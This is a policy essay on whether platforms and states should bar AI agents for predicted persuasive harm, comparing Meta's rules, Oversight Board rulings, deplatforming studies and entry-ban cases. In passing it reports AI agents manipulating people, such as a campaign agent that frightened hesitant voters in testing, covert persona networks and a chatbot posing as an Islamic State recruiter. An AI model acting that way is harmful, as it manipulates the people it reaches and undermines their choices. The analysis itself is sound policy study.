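Supporters of early exclusion can point to how fast agents work. Unlike a human propagandist, an agent doesn't need sleep, and it can hold thousands of conversations before a moderator reads the first complaint. It is also easy to copy, so by the time a platform bans one account for its conduct, the operator may be running fifty more with the same instructions. A rule that applies before registration could keep out all fifty if the platform can recognize them.

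They can also argue that some harm is impossible to undo. A change of opinion that lasts a week can still change a vote if the election falls within that week, and a person who sends their savings to a fraudster does not get them back by becoming skeptical later. The evidence that opinion changes fade seems to count against this argument, as does Costello and colleagues' finding that a later correction reversed the effect of the model's promotion of conspiracies, but both fading and correction can come after the person has acted. The case for acting early is therefore strongest where a brief change of mind can lead to an irreversible act, such as a vote, a large payment or violence. It is weak for general political discussion, where people have time to hear a reply.

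Opponents reply that the forecasts are poor. Velez and colleagues' results support them, since anyone who predicted the effect of covert persuasion from the open conversation would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. An agent may also behave better in a test than in use. Defenders of early action can answer that a weak forecast may still justify a mild restriction. A platform that limits a new agent to fifty conversations a day, then raises the limit as the agent builds a record, does little damage if the forecast was wrong, but the same forecast would not justify a permanent ban.

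Another objection is that barring an agent because of a prediction punishes it when it has done nothing wrong. Driver licensing partly answers this, since an examiner who fails a learner isn't punishing them for a crash. But learners know what the test involves and can take it again. A platform that refuses agents because of an undisclosed risk score gives them neither the criteria nor another attempt, so its refusal is much closer to a penalty. The comparison is also weaker when a platform refuses an agent because other agents built on the same model have manipulated people, since a driving test judges the applicant's own performance.

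The objection with the most evidence is that persuasive ability also serves good ends. An agent can use the same ability to promote a conspiracy theory or to talk someone out of one, and the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment raised money for children. Those researchers add that low-cost persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals. A platform that made exceptions for good causes would be judging opinions again, so it is better to judge how an agent persuades. In Costello and colleagues' study, instructing the persuader to stay accurate removed much of the danger, and nobody had to judge its cause in advance.

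Under this approach, a platform should not refuse an agent merely because its model performs well in persuasion experiments. It could admit the agent with limits on message length and volume, and require it to disclose any instructions to persuade. A platform can refuse the campaign agent that tried to frighten hesitant voters until the operator has fixed it and it has passed a new test, because in testing it used illegitimate means on the people it was built to contact, shortly before they would cast votes they could not take back.

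## Precedents: account bans in content moderation

Platforms banned people for their influence on others long before AI agents arrived. The platforms' rules and the studies of the bans' effects are the closest precedent for excluding agents. Some of that experience applies directly to agents, but some depends on facts about people that are not true of software.

### Actors, behavior and content

A platform can remove an account because of who runs it, how it operates or what it posts. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) drew this distinction to help regulators and companies respond to online deception. Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns, as Russian military intelligence did through the false persona "Guccifer 2.0." Deceptive behavior includes bot networks, paid engagement and other techniques that make a few people look like many. Harmful content, such as an advertisement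 for a false cancer cure, is objectionable whoever posts it.

One campaign can involve all three. In September 2014, a group of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical disaster in Louisiana, which officials soon recognized as a hoax. It later became clear that the accounts had coordinated their posts to simulate a local panic. The platforms and the US government confirmed only years afterward that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had run the accounts. Anyone can judge a post, but usually only the platform can see how accounts work together, and identifying the operator may take a long investigation.

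The grounds for excluding agents do not match this scheme's categories one to one. Concealment is deceptive behavior. Manipulation can involve behavior, as when a hundred personas pretend to agree independently, or content, as when an agent invents a threat. Prediction is most like a rule about actors, because the platform relies on what it knows about the speaker before it has seen the speech.

### Meta's list of dangerous actors

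Meta "designates" people and groups under its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy and bans them from Facebook and Instagram, even if their posts are harmless. It considers their behavior both online and offline, and gives most weight to their ties to violence. Tier 1 of the policy includes terrorist groups, hate groups and large criminal organizations. Tier 2 includes armed groups that fight soldiers without targeting civilians, and "violence inducing entities," which may not have committed violence yet.

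Meta therefore already bans some actors on a prediction, but it also requires evidence of conduct. To fall into its general category of violence-inducing entities, a group must aim to use force to take over or disrupt a function such as policing, have taken a substantial step toward that aim on Meta's platforms, and have threatened or incited serious violence more than once. Before barring an AI agent on a prediction, a platform could similarly require evidence of a harmful purpose, a step toward it and a pattern of misconduct. A high score in a persuasion experiment would not be evidence of any of these.

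Meta can end a group's designation as dangerous if the group has given up violence and hate, does not symbolize them, and does not appear on certain US government lists, according to Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026. But Meta keeps its list of designations secret, citing security, legal risks and the danger that banned groups would evade enforcement. The Intercept (2023) reported that the list held thousands of names, including musical acts, and that Meta had admitted internally to removing more speech than it intended. A secret list of barred agents would be just as hard to correct, because operators could not find out whether their agents were on it.

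Meta designates individuals, organizations and networks of people, so an AI agent is not an obvious candidate for designation, but the policy can still apply to an agent's account. The chatbot that tried to recruit Jonathan Hall, for example, posed as an Islamic State leader. An account that did the same would break the rule against representing a designated group, whether a person or an AI wrote its posts.

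Meta also judges some accounts by which accounts they interact with. In September 2025, Facebook changed its rule on human trafficking so that interacting with violating accounts counts as a warning sign. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook can now remove accounts for interacting with violating content*, warns that people could lose accounts through association alone. An agent that answers everyone who writes to it would be especially exposed to such a rule.

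### Meta's rule on coordinated deception

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy applies regardless of content or ideology. It prohibits using fake accounts to deceive others about who is behind them, evade enforcement or abuse the reporting system. The most serious violation is "coordinated inauthentic behavior," a sophisticated operation centered on false identities, whose operators work to avoid detection or appear genuine. Meta calls this "foreign interference" if the operators are in a different country from their target audience.

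An earlier version of Meta's rule also required that the operators mainly sought to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition, so its investigators no longer need to prove a political aim. The rule could now cover a sophisticated network of fake personas selling diet pills.

Platforms could apply this rule to AI agents with little change. It would cover a hundred covert personas under one operator even if everything they posted were true. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated through fake accounts. The company said the content was not the reason, although François notes that it included hate speech and doctored pictures of politicians. If a network has infiltrated a genuine group, Meta may also remove only the infiltrators. Like a disclosure rule, this one does not cover openly labeled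 agents.

### Strikes for content

When Meta finds a post that breaks its content rules, it removes the post and may record a strike against the account. The first strike usually brings only a warning. More strikes bring longer restrictions and eventually a ban. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, strikes expire after a year, and Meta does not count most violations in posts more than 90 days old. Meta can ban an account immediately for a single severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

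This system assumes that the offender can learn. Meta lets users erase a strike by completing a short educational exercise. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports that more than 2.1 million Facebook users did so, over 80% of those who started. An agent could probably complete the exercise in seconds and then keep following the same instructions.

The system is also designed for offenders who post at a human pace. If Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user each time, it may count them as one strike. An agent could send thousands of abusive messages before the first removal and receive a single strike for all of them. A strike system for agents would need to account for how many people received the messages. It should also record strikes against the operator, not just the account.

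### Donald Trump's accounts

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. In a video and a statement posted on Facebook during the riot, Trump told the rioters to go home in peace but repeated the false claim that the election had been stolen. He also told them "We love you" and called them "great patriots." Facebook removed both posts and blocked him for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely. It later asked its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, whether the company had acted correctly.

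The Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension* decision upheld Facebook's block on Trump because he had praised people engaged in ongoing violence. But the Board rejected the indefinite term because Facebook's rules did not mention indefinite suspension and the company had no criteria for deciding when Trump could return. Facebook's normal penalties were to delete a post, suspend an account for a set time or close it permanently. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed. Facebook settled on a two-year suspension and restored the accounts in early 2023.

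The Board applied a three-part test from international human rights law. The rule must be clear and accessible, it must serve a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate to the risk. Where possible, a platform should therefore try milder measures first, such as not amplifying dangerous posts. The Board could not determine whether milder measures would have been enough in Trump's case, because Facebook refused to answer questions about how far its systems had spread his posts.

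The Board assessed the danger using six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts developed with UN support as guidance on when states should punish incitement to hatred. The right-hand column adapts each factor to agents.

| Factor | The Board's finding on Trump | A question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Tension over a false claim of election fraud, with violence under way | Is it addressing people during a riot, an election or a personal crisis? |
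| Speaker's status | The presidency gave his words authority | Do users trust it as an expert, an official or a friend? |
| Intent | Unproven, but he likely knew or should have known the risk | Did tests or complaints give the operator reason to expect harm? |
| Content and form | Praise for the rioters alongside a call to go home | Does it encourage violence while adding a disclaimer? |
| Reach | At least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram | How many different people do all the operator's agents reach? |
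| Imminence | Rioters were inside the Capitol | Could a user act before anyone can intervene? |

The Board's approach to intent is especially useful in cases involving agents. The Board had to establish only what Trump should have foreseen, not what he wanted, and a platform can hold an agent's operator to the same standard.

The decision implies that a platform should publish its rule in advance, show a serious risk in context, choose the mildest measure that will work and set a definite term. The Board also wanted Facebook to check whether the risk had receded before a suspension ended, and to impose another fixed term if it had not. Time away may allow a crisis to pass for a person, but a thirty-day wait will not change an agent's instructions. Requiring a correction and a new test, as for the campaign agent, would therefore satisfy the Board's demand for criteria better than a fixed end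 date.

### The Board's first permanent ban case

The Oversight Board first ruled on a permanent account ban in June 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta considered the threats serious enough to close the account before it reached the strike limit, and it also closed other accounts linked to the same user. The Board agreed with the ban.

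The Board was much more critical of the system behind the ban. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It had already restricted the account ten times for other violations, but only by stopping the user from broadcasting live. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so it had no penalty between this minor one and a permanent ban. The Board also found that Meta gave the threshold for a 30-day restriction on posting as five strikes on one page and ten on another. EU law already requires platforms to do some of what the Board proposed on reasons and appeals.

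The Board suggested a read-only mode, in which a suspended user can read but not post. This would suit many agents. An assistant that had harassed strangers could still summarize posts for its owner while the operator fixed the problem.

### What bans achieve

Bans usually reduce the attention banned people receive. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, studied 165 bans of 101 influencers. They measured attention using Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which capture interest in a person wherever they post, and compared banned influencers with others who were banned later. They estimated that, after twelve months, bans had reduced attention by 63% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia. Temporary bans also reduced attention, which supports the Board's preference for fixed terms.

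The estimate assumes that attention to both groups would have followed similar trends without the bans. This may not hold if platforms tend to ban people at the height of a scandal, when interest would soon have fallen anyway. Searches also measure curiosity, and someone can stop looking up a conspiracy theorist while still believing the theory.

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, had better data on what people saw. Both worked at Meta, so they had access to daily records, but their employer had an interest in the result. They examined six operations in which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once, and followed 26,359 people in the organizations' audiences. Before the removals, these people saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, as measured by Facebook's own classifier. Afterward they saw nearly half a post fewer a day, a drop of about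 a tenth. The drop remained when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members, so other hateful posts had not simply replaced those members' posts.

The average combined two different responses. People who had seen little of the organization's material saw and produced less hate, while those who had seen the most initially reacted by seeking out and producing more, though this backlash faded within two months. This is encouraging for platforms that want to protect potential recruits, because the people who responded best were those the organization had not yet won over.

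Twitter carried out a much larger removal after the Capitol riot, closing about 70,000 accounts. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) followed more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterward. The cause is hard to isolate because the riot, the bans and the end of Trump's presidency all came within two weeks.

*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compares Twitter users with similar Reddit users, who had been exposed to the same news, to try to separate the effect of the bans from that of the news. The researchers had surveyed the Twitter users before the riot and judged their later politics by the news sites they shared. Right after the bans, the Twitter users became more extreme, by about the ideological distance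 between the Washington Post and the more left-wing HuffPost. Over the following year, they drifted back toward the center. The Reddit users showed neither pattern. However, conservatives were less likely to remain active on Twitter, so the later figures may leave out some of the people who most resented the bans.

The gains from a ban may not last either. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that content from the community of right-wing US leaders that had included Trump's account fell sharply and then partly recovered. A platform that judged a ban by its first month could therefore mistake a temporary drop for success or a brief backlash for failure.

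### Where banned users go

Some banned users move to sites with looser rules. Reddit banned two large communities in 2015, one devoted to racism and the other to mocking fat people. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review research that found the communities' members posted less on Reddit afterward, and less abusively. Members who moved to Voat, a Reddit imitation with little moderation, became more toxic there. Other studies in the review found that people banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic on Gab, a similar alternative. The hostile communities became harsher but smaller, because these sites attracted fewer newcomers than the mainstream platforms.

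Whether it is an improvement for banned users to move to another site depends partly on who else uses that site. Voat also had ordinary communities for jokes, games and technology, and *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected how the newcomers from Reddit affected them. Some users also stay active on both mainstream sites and harsher fringe sites, and can bring habits from the fringe sites back to the mainstream ones.

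Migration after a ban is easy to overstate. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that activity on Voat did not always rise together with talk there about moving from Reddit, so a surge on the receiving site may have other causes. The study could not trace individual users. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, could match accounts on Twitter with accounts on Gettr, an alternative platform. Users banned from Twitter posted similar content on Gettr to users active on both sites, but they were more likely to stay. Bans therefore do not always make people post harsher content, though they can give a rival site its most loyal users.

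Shutting down a whole service can achieve even less. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, and Parler's users became more active on other fringe sites. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* found no significant fall in their total activity on such sites. This is the closest parallel to barring a popular companion service, because its users can also look elsewhere for what it offered.

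### How far the comparison holds for agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, and much of what a person loses when banned does not apply to them. A banned influencer loses an audience that knows their name and may not follow them to another platform. A companion agent with devoted users is in a similar position. But an agent that replies to strangers under a new name each week has no audience to lose, and its operator can restart it with the same instructions and skills.

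A ban deters an operator only if replacing the account costs enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new account costs $2 to set up and earns $1 a day. If the platform closes each account after seven days, the operator makes $5 on every account and has no reason to stop. The platform can make the scheme unprofitable by catching accounts within two days or by raising the cost of a new account above $7. Giving the penalty a harsher name, such as "permanent suspension," does not change the operator's profit. Even high costs may not deter a state. François cites the security researcher Clint Watts, who calls well-funded operations "advanced persistent manipulators" and expects them to continue despite account closures.

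Copying also weakens part of the case for removing a whole network at once. Thomas and Wahedi argue that mass removal works against hate groups partly because returning members cannot find each other when no familiar accounts remain. An operator who controls a hundred agents already has a list of them and can reconnect them in minutes. The researchers' other explanation, that mass removal cuts the group off from casual followers, should still hold for agents that have built an audience.

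Content rules are harder to enforce in private conversations because they depend heavily on other people seeing a post and reporting it. Even when threats against a journalist were public, Meta was slow to act. Nobody else was reading Jaswant Singh Chail's messages to his Replika companion. An agent can also say something different to each user, so a moderator who checks ten conversations may miss a harmful one. Platforms can run test conversations, let users submit transcripts and require operators to keep records for investigating serious complaints. Reading every private chat would catch more harmful conversations, but it would put millions of innocent users under surveillance.

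Banning an AI agent also affects different interests from banning a person. People disagree about whether an agent has any interest of its own in speaking, but a platform does not have to settle that question, because a ban also affects the operator and the audience. An operator who can still post personally loses less than a person whose only account is closed. Someone who relies on an agent to write in a second language or because of a disability loses more.

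In the Trump decision, the Oversight Board held that silencing a political leader also affects people's right to hear from him, whether or not they support him. It relied on a treaty that protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. Readers have this interest even when the speaker is not human, since they can learn as much from a flood warning that software wrote. The interest is stronger when the audience would lose more. The Board saw little public interest in hearing from the Instagram user who threatened the journalist, despite his 70,000 followers. Readers would likewise lose little if a platform removed one of a hundred personas repeating the same message, and much more if it removed the only agent translating local news into their language.

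## Precedents: keeping speakers and foreign media out of a country

An entry ban keeps a person out of a country because of what officials expect to happen if that person enters. It is the closest legal parallel to barring an AI agent because of predicted harm, since the person has often done nothing wrong in the country that refuses them. British and American courts have reviewed such bans for decades and have disagreed about how much evidence a prediction needs. Governments have also barred foreign broadcasters, apps and AI services, though often for reasons that have little to do with influence.

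### The British power to exclude

The UK's Home Secretary can exclude a foreign national whose presence would not be "conducive to the public good." The phrase has no fixed definition, and the person need not have committed a crime. At the time of the first case below, people whom the Home Secretary had personally excluded had no ordinary right of appeal. They could only seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the minister acted lawfully but does not remake the decision.

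In August 2005, a few weeks after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, Home Secretary Charles Clarke published a list of "unacceptable behaviours" that would normally lead to exclusion or deportation. It applies to foreign nationals who use speeches, sermons, publications, websites or a position such as teacher or youth leader to express views that:

- foment, justify or glorify terrorist violence
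- seek to provoke others to terrorist acts
- foment other serious crime or seek to provoke others to commit it
- foster hatred that might lead to violence between communities in the UK

Officials can check the first three criteria against what a person has said, but for the fourth they must also judge what the hatred might lead to. A platform could adopt the first three for agents almost unchanged, since a transcript will show whether an agent praised a bombing. But the list is only indicative, and the Home Secretary can exclude people for other reasons. The government still uses this wider power against speakers. In April 2025 it refused entry to Renaud Camus, the French writer who popularized the "great replacement" conspiracy theory.

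### Louis Farrakhan

Louis Farrakhan leads the Nation of Islam, a Black religious and political movement based in Chicago. The UK first excluded him in 1986 because the Home Secretary thought his public statements made him likely to cause racial disharmony and perhaps to commit the crime of inciting racial hatred. By November 2000 the government was instead predicting that a visit would threaten relations between Muslims and Jews at a time of tension in the Middle East, and that his meetings might lead to disorder.

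The government relied on Farrakhan's past antisemitic statements, on a 1998 disturbance outside a public inquiry where police arrested three Nation of Islam members, and on consultations it kept largely confidential. The government also acknowledged in its own letter that no other country excluded him, that his visits to Australia, Canada and Israel had been unobjectionable, and that recordings of his speeches circulated freely in Britain. He had also signed a promise not to vilify any group during his stay. A High Court judge found no more than a "nominal risk" to community relations and overturned the ban.

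The Court of Appeal restored the ban on Farrakhan in *R (Farrakhan) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2002), though it called the case "finely balanced." It held that the ban engaged the right to freedom of expression, because the government did not want Farrakhan to address meetings. But it gave the Home Secretary wide discretion because this was an immigration decision, he had made it personally after long consultation, he had better information than the judges, and he answered to the voters. The ban also denied Farrakhan only "a particular forum," since he could still reach British listeners by any means except in person. The judges added that the Home Secretary should have explained more about the advice he had received.

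The government's lawyer agreed with the court that Farrakhan's presence might be a catalyst for disorder, partly because of his reputation. Such a prediction is hard for a speaker to rebut, because he can promise only his own good behavior and not that of his supporters and opponents.

### Geert Wilders

Two members of the House of Lords invited Geert Wilders, a Dutch member of parliament, to show his film *Fitna* at Westminster on February 12, 2009, and answer questions. The film mixes readings from the Koran with images of atrocities. Two days before the visit, the Home Office wrote that his statements about Muslims "would threaten community harmony, and therefore public security." He flew to London anyway, and an immigration officer at Heathrow turned him back and added that his presence could lead to violence between communities.

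In *GW v An Immigration Officer, Heathrow* (2009), the Asylum and Immigration Tribunal overturned the decision to keep Wilders out, calling the government's forecast "entirely speculative." The government had disclosed little evidence, and that evidence contradicted its forecast. Wilders had visited Britain before without trouble, and no disorder had followed when the organizers held the Westminster meetings without him and showed the film. The government pointed out that Dutch prosecutors had charged him with inciting hatred, but the tribunal replied that a prosecution is not a conviction.

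Wilders also had a stronger legal position than Farrakhan. As an EU citizen he had a right to enter the UK, which the government could override only if his own conduct posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The tribunal took this to mean conduct prohibited by British law, because otherwise the government could stop a Dutchman from doing what a British citizen may do. It also heard a full appeal, so it could weigh the evidence itself. Since Brexit, EU citizens visiting Britain no longer have this right of entry, so a Dutch politician turned away today would be in a position closer to Farrakhan's.

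The tribunal found the ban unnecessary because the police could deal with any disorder and the government could remove Wilders after his arrival if a real threat emerged.

### Maryam Rajavi

Maryam Rajavi is an Iranian dissident who lives in Paris. She is in effect the leader of Mujahedin e-Khalq, an organization that supported terrorist violence in Iran until 2001 and has since become non-violent. The UK excluded her in 1997. In December 2010 Lord Carlile and two other members of the House of Lords asked the Home Secretary to lift the ban so that she could speak about democracy and human rights at Westminster.

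The Home Secretary refused because she expected Iran to treat the visit as a hostile act. The Foreign Office predicted reprisals against British nationals, embassy property and about a hundred local staff, as well as damage to talks on Iran's nuclear program. It had some evidence for this. When Britain took the organization off its list of terrorist groups in 2008, the decision set off protests outside the embassy in Tehran. In November 2011 paramilitaries ransacked the embassy's compounds for six hours, and the police let them. According to the UKSC Blog, witnesses for Rajavi's side, including a former Home Secretary, called the fears exaggerated.

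The UK Supreme Court upheld the ban by four votes to one in *R (Lord Carlile) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2014). Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that a court can assess whether such a forecast is rational but not whether it is correct. Several forecasts may be reasonable, and the minister's need only be one of them. A court must still ask whether the facts behind the forecast are solid enough to justify the restriction, and whether a milder measure would do. In this case, the members of parliament could still talk to Rajavi by video link or meet her in France.

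Lord Kerr, who dissented, accepted that the government had identified real risks. But according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, he gave more weight to the restriction on speech, which was immediate and certain, than to the risks, which were unpredictable. He also thought the court should consider that any retaliation would be rooted in anti-democratic beliefs.

In Rajavi's case, the government feared the anger of a third party, as it partly did in Farrakhan's. Nobody argued that she would mislead her audience or win it over to anything harmful. The decision against Wilders, which failed, was the only one that relied heavily on how a speaker might affect people's attitudes, with its claim that he could "foster hate."

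A platform should be wary of barring an agent because of harm that people angry at it might do. Suppose a labeled agent argues politely for an end to fox hunting, and hunters threaten to attack its operator's office. If the threat is reason enough to remove the agent, anyone can silence an agent by threatening violence. A state responsible for embassy staff in Tehran may sometimes have to give in to such a threat, but a platform can usually act against the people who make it.

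### Ernest Mandel and the right to hear

In the best-known American case, the government refused to admit Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist journalist and economist who had been invited to speak at a 1969 conference at Stanford University and then at other universities. A 1952 law barred foreigners who advocated communism, but the Attorney General could waive the bar for a temporary visit. Mandel had received waivers in 1962 and 1968. The government denied him another because it said he had gone far beyond the stated purposes of his 1968 trip. He had reportedly accepted extra speaking engagements and attended a reception where others raised money for French students. The State Department conceded that he might not have been told about the conditions he had broken.

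In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), Mandel had no constitutional right to enter the United States, as his lawyers conceded, so the case rested on the rights of the American professors who wanted to hear and debate him. The US Supreme Court agreed that the First Amendment protects a right to receive information and ideas. The government objected that the professors could read Mandel's books or listen to him by telephone, as a New York audience had done. The Court replied that face-to-face debate and questioning may have qualities of their own, so these alternatives did not remove the professors' interest altogether.

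The professors lost anyway, by six votes to three. The Court held that if the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for refusing a waiver, judges will not examine it further or weigh it against the audience's interest. The reason has to look lawful and be given in good faith, but the government doesn't have to prove it. The majority feared that courts would otherwise have to compare audiences by size and speakers by the quality of their ideas. The Court did not decide what would happen if the government gave no reason.

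Justice Douglas found nothing in the record to show that Mandel had knowingly abused his visa. Justice Marshall, also dissenting, objected that a merely legitimate interest had never before been enough to override a constitutional right. Their criticism is persuasive, because the majority's test allows a speaker to be kept out for breaking a condition that nobody told him about.

The case also illustrates a rule that bars a whole class but lets an official make exceptions. The law excluded communists, but between 1967 and 1971 the Attorney General received 25,440 requests for waivers that the State Department or a consul had recommended, and refused 43. For these applicants, exclusion depended in practice on an official's reasons for refusing a waiver. X's rule on AI-written replies has the same structure. It prohibits them unless the company approves, so an operator learns little from the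 rule without knowing how the company decides.

### Visa bans over "censorship"

In May 2025 the US State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners "complicit" in censoring Americans. In December it barred five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk in 2024 that X faced penalties if it did not curb illegal content. Breton responded, "Censorship isn't where you think it is" (Fortune, 2025). The other four ran private organizations. Imran Ahmed's group documents online hate, and Clare Melford's group rated news sites for disinformation risk. HateAid, led by Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, helps victims of online abuse get posts removed.

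These bans test the limits of the discretion in Mandel's case. The government also reversed its usual role by excluding people for trying to limit harmful influence online. An organization of researchers sued, and on July 14, 2026, the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

The government asked the court to apply the lenient test from Mandel's case. The court doubted that the test applied, because the policy also threatened people already living in the United States and burdened an American organization's own work. The court concluded that the policy would probably fail even the lenient test. Protecting Americans from foreign officials who use state power against their speech is a legitimate aim. But the government had not connected the four private figures to any use of such power, and it could not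 turn their reports and advocacy into a legitimate reason by calling them censorship. The policy also burdened only one side of the debate over moderation, because foreigners who argued for less moderation faced no comparable threat.

The ruling is preliminary and did not decide whether any of the five bans was lawful, but it identifies a problem with broad labels that also applies to platforms. The label "manipulative" can be misused in the same way as "censorship" if a platform applies it to agents on one side of an argument without examining what they did.

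### The EU's ban on RT

On March 1, 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, EU governments acting through the Council banned the distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The ban covered cable, satellite, internet providers and video platforms. RT's French channel sued, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban that July in *RT France v Council*.

The court relied on the facts that the Russian state controlled the channel, directly or indirectly, and that the channel's broadcasts had supported the invasion, for instance by presenting it as a defensive operation. The judges could check the claim about the broadcasts against examples the Council had submitted. They did not require evidence that any viewer had changed their mind.

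The court also considered milder measures and concluded that banning only certain programs or requiring an on-screen warning would not have achieved the Council's aims as effectively. The ban left the channel free to do research and interviews in the EU and to broadcast elsewhere. It initially ran only until July 31, 2022, a limit the court treated as important. The Council has since renewed the ban repeatedly, far beyond the period the court assessed, and added other outlets. The French channel announced in January 2023 that it was closing, after the authorities froze its bank accounts.

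The judges gave the audience's interest little independent weight. They reasoned that if the EU could justifiably stop the broadcasts, it could also justifiably stop people from receiving them. That inference is too hasty, because a viewer might want to watch Russian propaganda to understand or rebut it, and the broadcaster's bad behavior does not remove that interest.

### TikTok

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government defended the law with two arguments that commentators often treat as one.

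The US government argued that China could obtain information about TikTok's 170 million American users, including their locations and contacts, and use it for spying or blackmail. It also argued that China could secretly make ByteDance change which videos the app recommended. A federal appeals court accepted both arguments in December 2024. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok, but the court treated the government's concerns as a reasonable forecast of what a rival state might do.

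The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, relying only on the data argument. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. The justices found that Congress would have passed the law for data security alone, so they did not have to decide whether preventing covert influence could justify it. Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, was glad the Court had not relied on the covert influence argument, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

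The decision therefore gives little support to a government that wants to bar an AI agent for its predicted influence. It would give more support for barring an agent that sends users' private messages to a hostile state.

TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times, and in January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15%, while ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Within days, some users accused the new owners of suppressing posts critical of Trump, and the company blamed a power failure at a data center. Whatever the cause, the episode illustrates that a forced sale changes who can manipulate a feed without making manipulation any harder.

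### State blocks on AI services

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had no effective age check, and the authority thought the company had no valid legal basis for handling children's data. Influence was also part of the reason, as the authority warned that an app that intervenes in users' moods could increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems did not apply until two years later. In 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million.

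The same authority's order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 concerned personal data, not influence. The authority had asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, which the authority found wholly insufficient. DeepSeek's chatbot also avoids or distorts topics sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square killings, but the order was not based on that.

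In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualized images of real women and children. All three restored access within about three weeks, after promises of better safeguards. The serious harm was to the people pictured, and nobody claimed that Grok had changed users' beliefs. A Turkish court came closer to policing opinion in July 2025, when it blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan and others, but its order concerned particular statements rather than the chatbot's ability to persuade.

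Governments have thus often blocked AI services, but rarely for their effect on people's beliefs. Anyone citing one of these blocks as a precedent for an influence rule should first check why it was ordered.

### The cases compared

| Case | Ground | Evidence | Standard of review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrakhan, UK | Disorder and harm to community relations | Past statements, one disturbance, confidential advice | Proportionality, with wide discretion for the minister | Since 1986 at the time of the ruling, with reviews |
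| Wilders, UK | Threat to community harmony | His film and statements, a pending prosecution | Full appeal under EU free-movement law | Eight months, until the tribunal overturned it |
| Rajavi, UK | Iranian reprisals and diplomatic damage | Foreign Office assessment, attack on the embassy | Proportionality, with great weight for the government's forecast | Since 1997 at the time of the ruling, with reviews |
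| Mandel, US | Communist advocacy, with a waiver refused for past conduct | His views and his 1968 tour | A facially legitimate and bona fide reason | The visits he had applied for |
| "Censorship" visa policy, US | Alleged complicity in censorship | Reports, ratings, advocacy, an official letter | Probably unlawful even under the lenient test | May 2025 until a court suspended it in July 2026 |
| RT France, EU | State control and support for the invasion | Ownership and recorded broadcasts | Proportionality, with broad discretion for the Council | Five months at first, then repeated renewals |
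| TikTok, US | Chinese access to users' data | Ownership, scale of data collection, Chinese law | Intermediate scrutiny | Until a qualifying sale |
| Replika, Italy | Data protection, with risks to children and fragile users | No effective age check | Regulator's order, open to challenge in court | Provisional, with no fixed end |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Data protection | The company's answers to the regulator | Regulator's order, open to challenge in court | No fixed end |
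| Grok, three Asian countries | Sexualized images of real people | Images that users had made | Government orders | About three weeks or less |

The standard of review explains the outcomes of the Farrakhan and Wilders cases at least as well as the strength of the evidence does. Both men faced similar predictions, and both had visited other countries without trouble. Farrakhan lost before judges who deferred to the minister, while Wilders won before a tribunal that weighed the evidence for itself. An operator appealing an agent's exclusion should therefore ask whether the reviewer can reconsider the prediction or only check that it was made in good faith.

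### Listeners and AI agents

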